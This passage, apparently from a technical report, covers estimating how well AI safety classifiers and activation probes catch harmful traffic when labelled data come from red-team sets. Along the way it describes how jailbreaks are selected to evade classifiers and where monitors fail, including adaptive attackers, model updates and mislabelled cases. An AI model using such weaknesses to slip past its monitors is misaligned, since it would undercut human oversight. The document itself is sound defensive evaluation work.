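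In production, the new classifier passed 42.0% of items without review, compared with 20.5% for its predecessor, and had a slightly lower estimated miss rate of 13.2%. The team also used weighted miss rates to compare ways of retraining the model each month. If half of all items passed automatically, the original model would miss an average of 21.7% of bad items over the following months. Retraining on a representative random sample reduced this to 17.7%, and a more selective mixture of old and new examples reduced it to 13.3%. In a separate test on the last month, a model retrained on its own apparent errors missed 71.9% of bad items, compared with 15.6% for one retrained on random examples.

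Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights and report unweighted results as a secondary check. Capping probably makes the reported miss rate somewhat too low, because the large weights belong to audited items, which include every known miss. They don't report a weighted AUC, but the system stores the scores, labels and audit probabilities needed to calculate one for the traffic it handles.

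## Estimating weights for red-team sets that were never sampled

A red-team set has no design weights, because nobody drew its prompts from traffic. An evaluator can still estimate weights by modeling how the set differs from traffic. If the set has far too many questions about malware, for example, those questions get less weight. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they test a risk model on volunteers in a trial and want to know how well it would work in the general population. They know the volunteers' outcomes, but for the general population they know only people's characteristics.

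### Turning odds into weights

The method needs a labelled evaluation set, an unlabelled random sample of traffic, and some features X that the evaluator can measure in the same way in both. It has four steps:

1. Pool the two files and mark each conversation with its source.
2. Fit a model, such as a logistic regression, for the probability that a conversation with features X comes from traffic.
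3. Give each conversation in the evaluation set a weight equal to the odds: w(X) = Pr(traffic | X) / Pr(evaluation set | X).
4. Use these weights in the weighted AUC in place of design weights.

The ideal weight for an example with features X is the density of X in traffic divided by its density in the evaluation set. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, point out that this ratio is hard to estimate directly when there are many features. The odds that an example with features X comes from traffic rather than the evaluation set are easier to estimate and are proportional to the ratio. The constant of proportionality depends on the sizes of the two datasets and cancels in the AUC.

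The invented example below has two features, the topic and whether the classifier's score is low or high. With so few groups, the odds for each group are just the ratio of its two counts.

| Topic and score | Traffic sample | Evaluation set | Of which harmful | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, low | 8,900 | 200 | 10 | 44.5 |
| Everyday, high | 100 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Security, low | 900 | 350 | 140 | 2.57 |
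| Security, high | 100 | 400 | 360 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 535 | |

The AUC is 0.79 without weights and 0.57 with them. Most of the drop comes from the ten harmful everyday conversations with low scores, which now have 47% of the total weight on harmful examples.

The weighted figure is right only if two assumptions hold. The first is that, given X, the label has the same distribution in both sources. If 40% of low-scoring security conversations in the evaluation set are harmful, then 40% of those in traffic must be too. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of conversation in traffic can also occur in the evaluation set. The evaluation set can include kinds of conversation that never occur in traffic, because they get a weight of zero.

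The example satisfies positivity but almost certainly violates the label assumption. Its weighted base rate implies that 9.5% of conversations are harmful, which would be very unusual for a chatbot. Red-teamers write harmful prompts on purpose, so a low-scoring security prompt from a red-team set is far more likely to be harmful than one from an ordinary user. An evaluator should check the weighted base rate before looking at the AUC, since calculating it takes only one line of code.

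### Weighting, outcome modelling and both together

Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, proposed three estimators of the AUC for this situation. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, extended them to several labelled sources. Let m(X) be the modelled probability that a conversation with features X is harmful, fitted on the evaluation set. Let K(i,j) be 1 if conversation i has a higher score than j, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. (The published formulas ignore ties.) Each estimator is a weighted average of K over pairs:

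Weighting: pairs from the evaluation set with i harmful and j benign, each weighted by w(Xᵢ) w(Xⱼ)

Outcome model: all pairs from the traffic sample, each weighted by m(Xᵢ) [1 − m(Xⱼ)]

The outcome-model estimator computes AUC from the traffic scores, not the evaluation set's scores, and counts each unlabelled conversation as partly harmful and partly benign. The features X must therefore include the classifier's score, or enough information to determine it. If X contained only the topic, the model would assign the same probability of harm to high-scoring and low-scoring security questions, and the estimated AUC within that topic would be 0.5 however good the classifier was.

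The doubly robust estimator combines the two. Its numerator is

Σ w(Xᵢ) w(Xⱼ) K(i,j) over harmful-benign pairs in the evaluation set
+ Σ m(Xᵢ) [1 − m(Xⱼ)] K(i,j) over all pairs in the traffic sample
− Σ w(Xᵢ) w(Xⱼ) m(Xᵢ) [1 − m(Xⱼ)] K(i,j) over all pairs in the evaluation set

and its denominator is the same expression without K. If m is right, the first and third sums cancel on average, because m predicts the evaluation set's labels correctly, and the outcome-model estimator remains. If w is right, the second and third sums cancel, because weighting makes the evaluation set look like traffic whatever m is, and the weighting estimator remains. Unlike in the simpler estimators, the scale of the weights matters here, because the formula adds sums from two files. The odds must come from the same pooled data.

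Steingrimsson and Wen's team tested the three estimators on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people each. The outcome was more common in the studies (82%) than in the target population (75%). All three estimators were nearly unbiased for every performance measure, including the AUC. Using the study data without adjustment gave relative biases from 6% to 200%, depending on the measure.

They then evaluated a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The labelled data came from two large American screening trials. The target population was everyone in the United States eligible for screening, represented by 219 people in a national health survey.

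| | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust | Trials, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.704 | 0.680 | 0.689 | 0.700 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 83% | 84% | 61% |
| Specificity | 41% | 40% | 41% | 67% |

Survey participants had smoked for longer than trial participants and had more diabetes and heart disease. More of them exceeded the model's fixed threshold as a result, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. The AUC hardly changed, and the adjusted estimates fall on both sides of the unadjusted one. The survey participants' outcomes are unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is closest to the true AUC. The choice of estimator alone changed the estimated AUC by 0.024, which is as large as many differences between competing classifiers.

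### What double robustness protects

A doubly robust estimator still works if one of its two models is wrong, and it also tolerates small errors in both. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for measures such as the mean squared error, the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. An evaluator can therefore use flexible machine-learning models, which converge too slowly to be safe in either of the simpler estimators.

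Double robustness does not protect against failures of the label assumption or positivity. Both w and m can describe the data perfectly and still give the wrong AUC, because neither model was fitted to labelled conversations from traffic. In the four-group example, all three estimators give exactly 0.57. Their agreement would reassure an evaluator worried about a badly fitted model, but it is not evidence that harm is as common in the traffic groups as in the evaluation set.

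### Choosing features for text

Medical researchers usually have a list of a few dozen characteristics, such as age and years of smoking. A conversation doesn't come with such a list, so the evaluator has to decide what X is.

The full text is the obvious candidate. A reviewer decides from the text whether a conversation is harmful, so if reviewers apply one policy to both sources, the same text should get the same label wherever it came from. This makes the label assumption about as plausible as it can be. The classifier also gives identical texts identical scores.

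Hardly any text appears in both the red-team set and the traffic sample, so the evaluator would have to estimate the odds that a text came from traffic by using similar texts, and a good model may separate the two sources easily. Red-team prompts may share templates, use a characteristic vocabulary or be much longer than ordinary messages. If the model separates the sources almost perfectly, nearly every evaluation prompt gets a weight close to zero, and the few that look like traffic determine the AUC estimate. Using a better model makes this worse. If traffic also contains kinds of conversation that no red-teamer wrote, positivity fails and no amount of data will produce the missing weights.

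In their audio study, Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues estimated the weights from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text or recording. Each embedding had 100 numbers and came from the classifier itself. Besides logistic regression, they tried a nearest-neighbour method and kernel density estimation, which was unstable with 100 numbers and worked only after they reduced them to eight. Both methods recovered the true accuracy well on the cluster-based samples, where logistic regression overcorrected, but did worse than logistic regression on the samples chosen for variety. Neither helped with the recordings the classifier was least sure about, where logistic regression had also failed. Red-team sets resemble that case, because people often decide whether to keep a prompt based on how the system responded to it. An evaluator with a real red-team set also doesn't know the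 true accuracy, so can't tell which method works.

Coarse features, such as topic, length, language and number of turns, make overlap much easier to achieve. For example, both files will contain short English questions about network security. But the score is no longer a function of X, so the assumptions must cover the score too. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison*, state the extra condition that, given X and the label, the score must have the same distribution in both sources. Together with the label assumption, this means that the joint distribution of label and score must be the same in both sources within each group defined by X.

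Jailbreaks violate this condition by design. Their writers discard the attempts that the classifier catches and keep the ones that get past it, so harmful security prompts in a red-team set will tend to score lower than harmful security prompts of the same length in traffic. In the invented example from the first section, 70% of harmful requests in the test set were disguised, compared with 20% in traffic. If weighting by topic corrected the benign mix completely but left the disguised share at 70%, the AUC would rise from 0.79 to 0.89, still short of the 0.96 in traffic. Weighting by whether a request is disguised as well would remove the remaining error, but only if the evaluator could measure disguise equally well in unlabelled traffic, where a well-disguised request is hard to recognise.

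Adding the score to X, as in the four-group example, removes the condition on scores but makes the label assumption less plausible, because low-scoring conversations are largely successful attacks in a red-team set and almost all harmless chat in traffic. Using the score as the only feature is no better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, note that the probability of a positive label at a given score can differ between sources even when the probability at any given X is the same. Their method condenses X into two numbers, one predicting the source and one predicting the label, and estimates the weights from those. This makes long feature lists manageable, but the features must still satisfy the label assumption.

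X should exclude features that identify the source but are unrelated to the classifier's errors. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) call a feature associated with a model's errors a "prediction error modifier". Performance changes when such features are distributed differently in the two populations. File format or collection date may perfectly separate red-team prompts from traffic, but if neither is related to the label or the score, including them only makes the weights more extreme.

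When harm is rare, the evaluator needs to estimate weights only for the harmful class, because the unlabelled traffic sample is almost entirely benign and can serve as the benign class without weighting. Comparing harmful conversations with all traffic gives their mean rank, which differs from the AUC by at most 0.001 at a base rate of 0.2%. However, the assumptions behind the weights are weakest for the harmful class, because unlabelled traffic shows what users talk about but not what harmful users say.

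### Using a known base rate

Sometimes a team has an estimate of the base rate from another source, such as an earlier labelled sample. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, show how to use it to relax the label assumption. Their exponential tilt model assumes that the odds of harm differ between the sources by the same factor at every X:

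odds of harm in traffic = e^γ × odds of harm in the evaluation set

If γ is zero, the label assumption holds. Otherwise, the probability of harm in traffic is

m_γ(X) = e^γ m(X) / [1 − m(X) + e^γ m(X)]

The evaluator can't estimate γ from the labels, because none of them come from traffic. But only one value of γ makes the average of m_γ(X) over the traffic sample equal the known base rate, and a computer can find it by trial and error. If the base rate is uncertain, the evaluator can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible base rates.

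The paper's example model predicts death within ten years among heart patients. The death rate in the labelled group was 18.6%, and the researchers tried target rates from half to double that. These rates correspond to γ from −0.95 to 1.25, and over this range the model's estimated Brier score (its mean squared error) went from 0.11 to 0.27.

They leave the AUC to future work, and the 2024 paper applies the tilt only to sensitivity. The tilt can be extended to the AUC simply by replacing m with m_γ in the outcome-model estimator. An older method, in *Doubly robust estimation of the area under the receiver operating*, lets an analyst vary the assumed amount of leftover selection bias and see how the AUC changes, though it deals with patients who never had a confirmatory test rather than with two populations.

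In the four-group example, a base rate of 0.2% requires dividing the odds of harm by about 99 (γ = −4.6). This correction is far larger than any in the heart study and raises the AUC from 0.57 to 0.72.

The new figure depends on the tilt model's assumption that whoever built the evaluation set over-recruited harmful conversations by the same factor in every group. Red-teamers who look for prompts that fool the classifier over-recruit harmful conversations with low scores more than those with high scores. A team that built its set from conversations the classifier had already caught would do the opposite. The table shows the effect of a fivefold difference in over-recruitment. The base rate is 0.2% in every row but the first.

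| Over-representation of harm in the evaluation set | Harmful share of low-scoring security traffic | Harmful share of high-scoring security traffic | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary estimated weights) | 40% | 90% | 0.57 |
| Same factor everywhere | 0.7% | 8.3% | 0.72 |
| Five times greater at low scores | 0.2% | 14.2% | 0.89 |
| Five times greater at high scores | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.57 |

Even when the base rate is known exactly, the AUC could therefore be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.89, and a larger difference between groups would widen the range. Varying γ alone would hide this uncertainty, because once harm is rare in every group, a further change in γ scales all the harmful shares almost equally. The AUC then barely changes and looks more robust than it is. A useful sensitivity analysis has to let the factor depend on the score.

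The tilt also weakens double robustness. The main version of the 2023 estimator gives the right result only if the model for m is right, and a correct model of the source is no longer enough. An alternative version restores double robustness but requires a simple parametric model of how conversations ended up in each source, which rules out flexible machine learning for that part.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes code for other ways to use a known base rate. The code moves a yes-or-no marker to a population with a different base rate under one of three assumptions: the marker's predictive values stay the same, its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, or one odds ratio links the two populations. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every threshold, so does the AUC, and no reweighting is necessary. For a red-team set, this assumption would mean that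 its attacks were already a representative sample of the harmful conversations in traffic.

### When only totals are available

An evaluator may know how harmful traffic divides into categories, for example from a company's enforcement reports. Each harmful conversation in category c can then have the weight

w(c) = share of c in harmful traffic / share of c in the harmful evaluation set

In the next invented example, the red-team set concentrates on weapons, while most harmful traffic is fraud. Each category's AUC measures how well the classifier separates that category from benign traffic.

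| Category | AUC | Share of red-team set | Share of harmful traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.95 | 60% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.90 | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Fraud | 0.80 | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| **All harmful** | | **AUC 0.92** | **AUC 0.83** | |

This needs no model or base rate, but it assumes that fraud attempts in the red-team set get the same scores as fraud attempts in traffic. That is again doubtful for prompts written to evade detection. The category shares may also be wrong. If they come from conversations that a classifier flagged, they under-represent whatever it misses.

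Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used the same kind of weights for a different purpose in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*. They estimated each patient's probability of disease from language-model embeddings of earlier hospital notes. They then reweighted the X-rays so that this probability was independent of the diagnosis, assuming that the distribution of images for a given diagnosis and probability stayed the same. The models performed worse on the reweighted data. Some estimated probabilities were near 0 or 1 and would have produced enormous weights, so the team limited the probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

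Liu and colleagues generalise this idea to any summary statistics. Their calibration weights don't require a traffic sample, only averages such as the mean length of a conversation and the share in each language. Among all the sets of weights that reproduce those averages, the method picks the most even one. The solution has the form

qᵢ = exp[λ · g(Xᵢ)] / Σₖ exp[λ · g(Xₖ)]

where g(X) lists the features to match and λ is the set of numbers that makes the weighted averages come out right. A red-teaming firm could apply this without ever seeing a customer's traffic. The weights match only what is in g, however. Matching average length and the share of security questions doesn't ensure the right number of *long* security questions, which matters for a classifier that fails on long prompts.

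Liu and colleagues' proof that calibration gives the right AUC in large samples assumes that the logarithm of the inclusion probability is a linear function of g(X). This is a model of the sampling, although they list not needing one as an advantage of calibration. Their doubly robust versions also don't suit safety evaluation, because they need target data with known outcomes and missing test results, while a company's traffic has a score for every conversation and hardly any labels.

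### Checking the weights

The simplest check is balance. After weighting, the evaluation set should have about the same average length, topic shares and other features as the traffic sample. It helps to also compare combinations of features and some features that the evaluator left out of the model, where a poor fit is most likely to show. If the score isn't in X, comparing its distribution is especially useful. But balance doesn't test the labels. The four-group example is perfectly balanced and still has an absurd base rate.

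The weights should add up to roughly the number of conversations in the traffic sample. A much smaller total suggests that part of traffic has no counterpart in the evaluation set. The effective sample size of each class shows how much the result depends on a few conversations. In the example, the 535 harmful conversations have an effective size of 43. Confidence intervals also have to account for uncertainty in the estimated weights, so each bootstrap replicate should resample both files and refit the models.

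A team with several red-team sets can reweight each one to the same traffic and compare the AUCs. If they differ by more than sampling error, at least one set violates the assumptions, as Steingrimsson and Wen's team note for medical studies, though the comparison can't identify which one. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because every set may over-represent the same successful attacks.

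A stronger test is to predict the AUC on unlabelled data and then check the prediction against the labels. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) did this twice in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*. They study a score trained on cheap labels, such as a language-model judge's, when a small set of human labels comes from a different population than the target data. Their estimator starts with an outcome model and adds two weighted corrections. One uses the human labels to correct the outcome model, and the other uses the cheap labels to account for error in the trained score.

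The first test used Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The human labels came from an early period and the target was a later one. The second test used Californian census records, with the true incomes of 447 people and a language model's guesses for another 552. The researchers sampled by age to make the two groups differ.

| AUC | Chatbot Arena | Income |
|---|---|---|
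| Outcome model alone | 0.797 | 0.707 |
| With the human-label correction | 0.825 | 0.838 |
| With both corrections | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| From the labels revealed later | 0.810 to 0.812 | 0.855 |

The full method was the closest of the three on income and the furthest off on Chatbot Arena, where the revealed AUC fell just below its 95% interval of 0.814 to 0.881. Shi and colleagues caution that the revealed AUCs are for one fitted score, whereas the method estimates the AUC of the ideal score that unlimited cheap labels would produce. A deployed safety classifier is already fixed, so its evaluator would need only the human-label correction, which was off by less than 0.02 in both tests. The outcome model alone was off by 0.15 on income. Neither test used labelled examples chosen to fool the score, so estimates from a red-team set would probably be worse.

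For a safety classifier, the equivalent test is to label a small probability sample of traffic. Comparing the AUC from that sample directly with the reweighted AUC has little statistical power. If their standard errors are 0.044 and 0.03, the difference has to exceed about 0.10 to be statistically significant.

It is more efficient to test the assumptions group by group. In the four-group example, ordinary estimated weights imply that 200 low-scoring security conversations from traffic would include 80 harmful ones. A reviewer could label those 200 in an afternoon, and finding only one or two harmful ones would refute the label assumption. Those labels could not distinguish between the three remaining rows of the tilt table, which all predict between zero and two harmful conversations. Labels for the 200 high-scoring conversations in the traffic sample could, because the three rows predict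 about 9, 16 and 3 harmful ones.

If the base rate is 0.2%, the sample of 10,000 should contain about 20 harmful conversations, so finding 9 with high scores would put the true positive rate at about 45%. In this example, that is enough to calculate the AUC without the red-team set.

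## Where weighting fails

Weighting can correct the mix of conversations in a sample, but it can't make up for a kind of conversation that the sample lacks, and it can magnify the effect of a wrong label.

### Traffic with no counterpart in the sample

Some harmful conversations may have no chance of entering the sample. A contract may forbid the company from reading its business customers' messages, or the reviewers' tool may not open attached files. Labelling only flagged conversations is an extreme case. Suppose that a share u of harmful traffic is missing in this way, that the benign sample is complete, and that the weighted AUC for everything else is A. Each missing harmful conversation outscores somewhere between none and all of the benign ones, so

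(1 − u)A ≤ AUC ≤ (1 − u)A + u

If the AUC on the sampled traffic is A = 0.95 and a share u = 0.2 of harmful traffic is missing from the sample, the overall AUC is between 0.76 and 0.96. The missing traffic could lower the AUC by 0.19 but raise it by only 0.01, because 0.95 is already close to the maximum of 1. To guarantee an AUC of at least 0.90, u could be no more than about 5%. If a share v of benign traffic is missing too, the sample covers only a share c = (1 − u)(1 − v) of the harmful-benign pairs, and the AUC is between cA and cA + 1 − c. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, that range is 0.68 to 0.96.

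These limits ignore sampling error, and they depend on u, which can't be estimated from the sample. Logged scores for the missing conversations usually don't narrow the range much, because when harm is rare, any large block of traffic has enough low-scoring conversations that all of its harmful ones could be among them.

A few labels from the missing traffic help far more. If reviewers can label a random sample of it and find 20 harmful conversations, they can replace the 0.20-wide range with an estimate. The missing part then contributes a standard error of at most 0.2 × 0.5/√20, or about 0.02, because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. If nobody is allowed to read that traffic, the team should report the AUC for the traffic it could sample and the range for the whole population at a plausible u.

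### Cases the judge left undecided

A team can also lose coverage after sampling if it drops conversations that are hard to label. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's probe, which reads the activations of the company's model Beam at every token. A separate language model divides each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and applies a fixed series of policy questions to each chunk. When it is uncertain, it follows several branches, and the chunk gets a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Undecided chunks count in neither training nor evaluation.

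The test set had 25,004 harmful and 91,585 benign chunks. At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks. This figure is probably too high because the test set excluded chunks the judge was undecided about. Those chunks are likely to be near the boundary between legitimate security work and misuse, where the probe probably makes more errors, and its training data had no such cases. For the same reason, the measured false positive rate is probably too low and an AUC from this set would be too high. The direction of these biases isn't certain, because a judge can also be undecided when the policy is vague, and then no correct label exists.

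The published counts exclude undecided chunks, so the size of the bias is unclear. The limits above also apply to detection rates. If 10% of harmful chunks were undecided, the true detection rate would be between 83.8% and 93.8%, depending on how many of those the probe caught. If it caught 60% of them, the rate would be 89.8%. The best fix is to treat undecided chunks as another stratum, have experts label a random sample of them, and give each label the appropriate design weight.

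The test set also pools several sources. The next table shows the results for whole conversations at a stricter threshold, chosen to flag at most 1% of benign validation conversations.

| Source | Conversations | Harmful ones detected | Benign ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment data | 3,277 | 72.7% | 1.3% |
| Synthetic attacks and benign tasks | 2,145 | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 431 | 77.0% | 1.8% |
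| Handshake (vendor) | 429 | 93.2% | 3.6% |
| **All** | 6,282 | 80.2% | 1.0% |

The pooled detection rate is 7.5 points above the rate on deployment data. The mix of benign conversations also matters. Because the validation set contained harder benign cases, the 5% threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another dataset.

### Attackers who respond to the classifier

Deploying a classifier changes the traffic it later ranks. People whose harmful requests fail may give up, rephrase them or go elsewhere, while people whose requests succeed have a reason to come back. Harmful traffic therefore tends to shift towards whatever the classifier misses. The design weights remain correct for the month the sample came from, but they don't correct for this shift.

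In the invented example from the first section, 20% of harmful requests were disguised and the AUC was 0.96. If that share rises to 50%, the AUC falls to 0.92, and at 80% it falls to 0.87, even though the classifier ranks each type as well as before. In practice, the scores within each type would probably fall too, as people learn which versions get past the classifier.

Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had already carried out against Beam. About 8.27% of the original attempts succeeded, and 0.56% would have succeeded without being flagged by the probe at its 5% setting. But the agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the test shows how well the probe catches recorded attacks that weren't adapted to evade it. At least one attack succeeded on 77 of the 88 harmful tasks, and on 16 of those the probe missed at least one successful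 attack. For attackers who keep trying until something works and then reuse it, 16 in 88 is more relevant than 0.56%. A shadow deployment also can't show how attackers would adapt, because it blocks nothing and so gives them no reason to.

Weighting can't predict how people will react to the classifier. A team can draw small probability samples at regular intervals and after every change to the classifier, and date each AUC estimate. It can also commission red-teamers who see how the deployed system responds. Their results belong beside the weighted AUC as a separate test of determined attack, because an average of the two would measure neither performance on deployment traffic nor performance under attack.

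### Traffic that changes anyway

Harmful traffic also drifts when attackers aren't reacting to the classifier. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and kept it fixed. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, although they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The data only approximate real traffic, because many of the jailbreaks came from a website and appeared in the dataset in proportion to users' votes.

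Reweighting the first month's labels wouldn't have predicted that rise. A jailbreak that first appears in September has no counterpart in a February sample, so u grows as the labels age. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues caution that this works only when attacks change gradually. Retraining improves the detector but provides no new evidence about its AUC, so estimating the AUC still requires independent labels.

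*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026) studies routers, which choose which of several language models should answer a request. One part predicts from the text of 393 requests whether each of 44 models will respond harmfully. The prediction had an AUC of 0.856 when requests were split randomly between training and test, and 0.651 when the test requests came from harm categories absent from training. The difference suggests how much a random split can overstate performance on a new kind of attack. However, the study predicts models' behaviour rather than detecting harmful users, and it doesn't measure change over time, despite having "distribution shift" in its title.

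Bhatti and Vaddina's main result is that a model looks safer than it is when the same data are used to choose it and to score it. With two models to choose from, this lowered the chosen model's apparent harm rate by 0.003 under random splits and by 0.045 with categories held out. With all 44 models and categories held out, the difference was 0.113 when a response counted as harmful if either of two automatic judges said so, but 0.012 with one of those judges alone. A team that compares several classifiers on one weighted sample and reports the winner's AUC from that sample makes the same kind of error. It should choose the classifier on one sample and report its AUC from another.

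Since labels are expensive, it would help to know when traffic has changed enough to need new ones. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train probes to estimate the probability that a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. Without using labels from current traffic, their method raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become persistently more common than in a reference period. In each test run, they gradually added one of ten harm categories that the probes hadn't seen. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

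That is more than 50 times the 0.2% base rate in the three-stratum example. The category's share when the alarm goes off depends partly on how fast the category grows, but a rare new attack might never trigger it. Sandoval and Topcu also point out that the alarm can miss a change that leaves the frequency of doubtful verdicts the same. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that traffic hasn't changed. If the alarm goes off, the team should draw a fresh labelled sample.

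### A new model under the same classifier

A probe depends on the activations of the language model it reads, and companies update those models. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues reported that a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, chance level, after the embeddings it reads drifted by about one degree. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team watching confidence might not notice the drop in AUC.

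Sahoo and colleagues didn't test an actual update, however. They added artificial noise to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments, and their figure of one degree doesn't match their formula for random noise. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions, giving a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. The embedding has length 1, so the noise turns it by about 31 degrees. In another test, they moved every embedding by the same small vector. That adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, which should hardly change the AUC, yet they report a collapse there as well. They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

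Tests on real model changes show smaller losses in AUC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while altering two open models in twelve ways, testing 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning reduced it by a median of 0.037 to 0.057, and between 43% and 54% of the fine-tuned cases lost at least 0.05. For harmfulness probes, the median loss over all updates was 0.024. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the relevant information had moved rather than disappeared.

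Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined 16 public model updates and found almost no effect on ranking, with the AUC changing by at most 0.0058 in 18 comparisons. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also warns that a measured change in a model's representations doesn't by itself mean a probe has stopped working. It is unclear why Duan found larger losses. The studies used different models, updates and probes. Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over tokens.

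Error rates at a fixed threshold could change substantially even when the AUC was stable. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the update. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved afterwards. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%.

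A team that has kept its labelled sample can easily fix both problems. It can run the stored conversations through the new model and recompute the weighted AUC with the old labels and design weights. This works for a classifier that scores users' messages, but one that scores the model's replies needs new replies and new labels. The team can then reset the threshold on stored benign prompts. In nine comparisons where Shire and Kim did this, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. The team should protect the stored prompts from contamination, because when ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

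### Wrong labels with large weights

In the three-stratum example, each of the 900 labelled conversations from the ordinary stratum has a weight of 1,000. If a reviewer wrongly marks one as harmful, it counts as much as the 500 correctly labelled harmful conversations from the flagged stratum combined, because each of those has a weight of 2. The next table assumes that the mislabelled conversations all have low scores.

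| Benign conversations marked harmful, out of 900 | Apparent base rate | Weighted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.593 |

One such error would lower the unweighted AUC by about 0.001. Conversely, if a reviewer overlooks one of the four low-scoring harmful conversations in the borderline stratum, where the weight is 100, the weighted AUC rises to 0.895.

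A general formula shows why rare harm makes this so severe. Let α be the weighted share of conversations labelled harmful that are really benign, and β the weighted share of those labelled benign that are really harmful. If the errors are unrelated to the score within each true class, then

Measured AUC − ½ = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − ½)

because a wrongly labelled conversation is a random draw from the other class. Suppose a labeller finds every harmful conversation but wrongly marks 0.1% of benign ones. At a base rate of 0.2%, α is one-third, and an AUC of 0.875 appears as 0.75. On a set where half the conversations are harmful, the same labeller would reduce the AUC by less than 0.001.

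Automatic judges make far more errors than that on existing datasets. The judge that Sandoval and Topcu used agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.84 and 0.77. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, and the judge would probably do better on everyday conversations. But even a 1% error rate would produce about nine false positives among the 900 ordinary conversations. After weighting, those nine would represent 9,000 conversations in traffic where only about 2,000 are harmful.

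Reversing the formula can correct the AUC if experts relabel a random sample to estimate α and β. But the formula's assumption fails when the judge and the classifier find the same conversations confusing. Alfano and colleagues found signs of label errors related to the scores. They read chunks that their probe had flagged but the judge had labelled benign, in conversations containing other harmful chunks, and many appeared harmful. These errors make the probe look worse than it is. But the probe learned from the same judge's labels, so the two may share mistakes that make it look better. Strictly, the 93.1% figure measures the probe's agreement with the judge.

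Extra labeling effort is better spent where the weights are large. Two reviewers can independently label every conversation in the ordinary and borderline strata, and a third can settle disagreements. If each reviewer wrongly marks 0.5% of benign conversations as harmful and their errors are independent, the expected number that both wrongly mark among the 900 is about 0.02, compared with 4.5 for a single reviewer. Real reviewers will sometimes make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. Checking only the conversations marked harmful takes less work, but it can't correct harmful conversations that were labeled benign. Under any procedure, reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's score.

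### Scores on different scales

An AUC is meaningful only if scores are comparable across the two classes. After a model update they may not be, even if the classifier ranks conversations equally well within each version. Suppose scores are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.95 under both versions, and an update raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations. Then the false positive rate at a fixed threshold would rise from 1% to about 15%, as in Shire and Kim's worst case.

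| Where the scores come from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both classes from the same version | 0.95 |
| Half of each class from each version | 0.92 |
| Harmful from the old version, benign from the new | 0.77 |
| Harmful from the new version, benign from the old | 0.99 |

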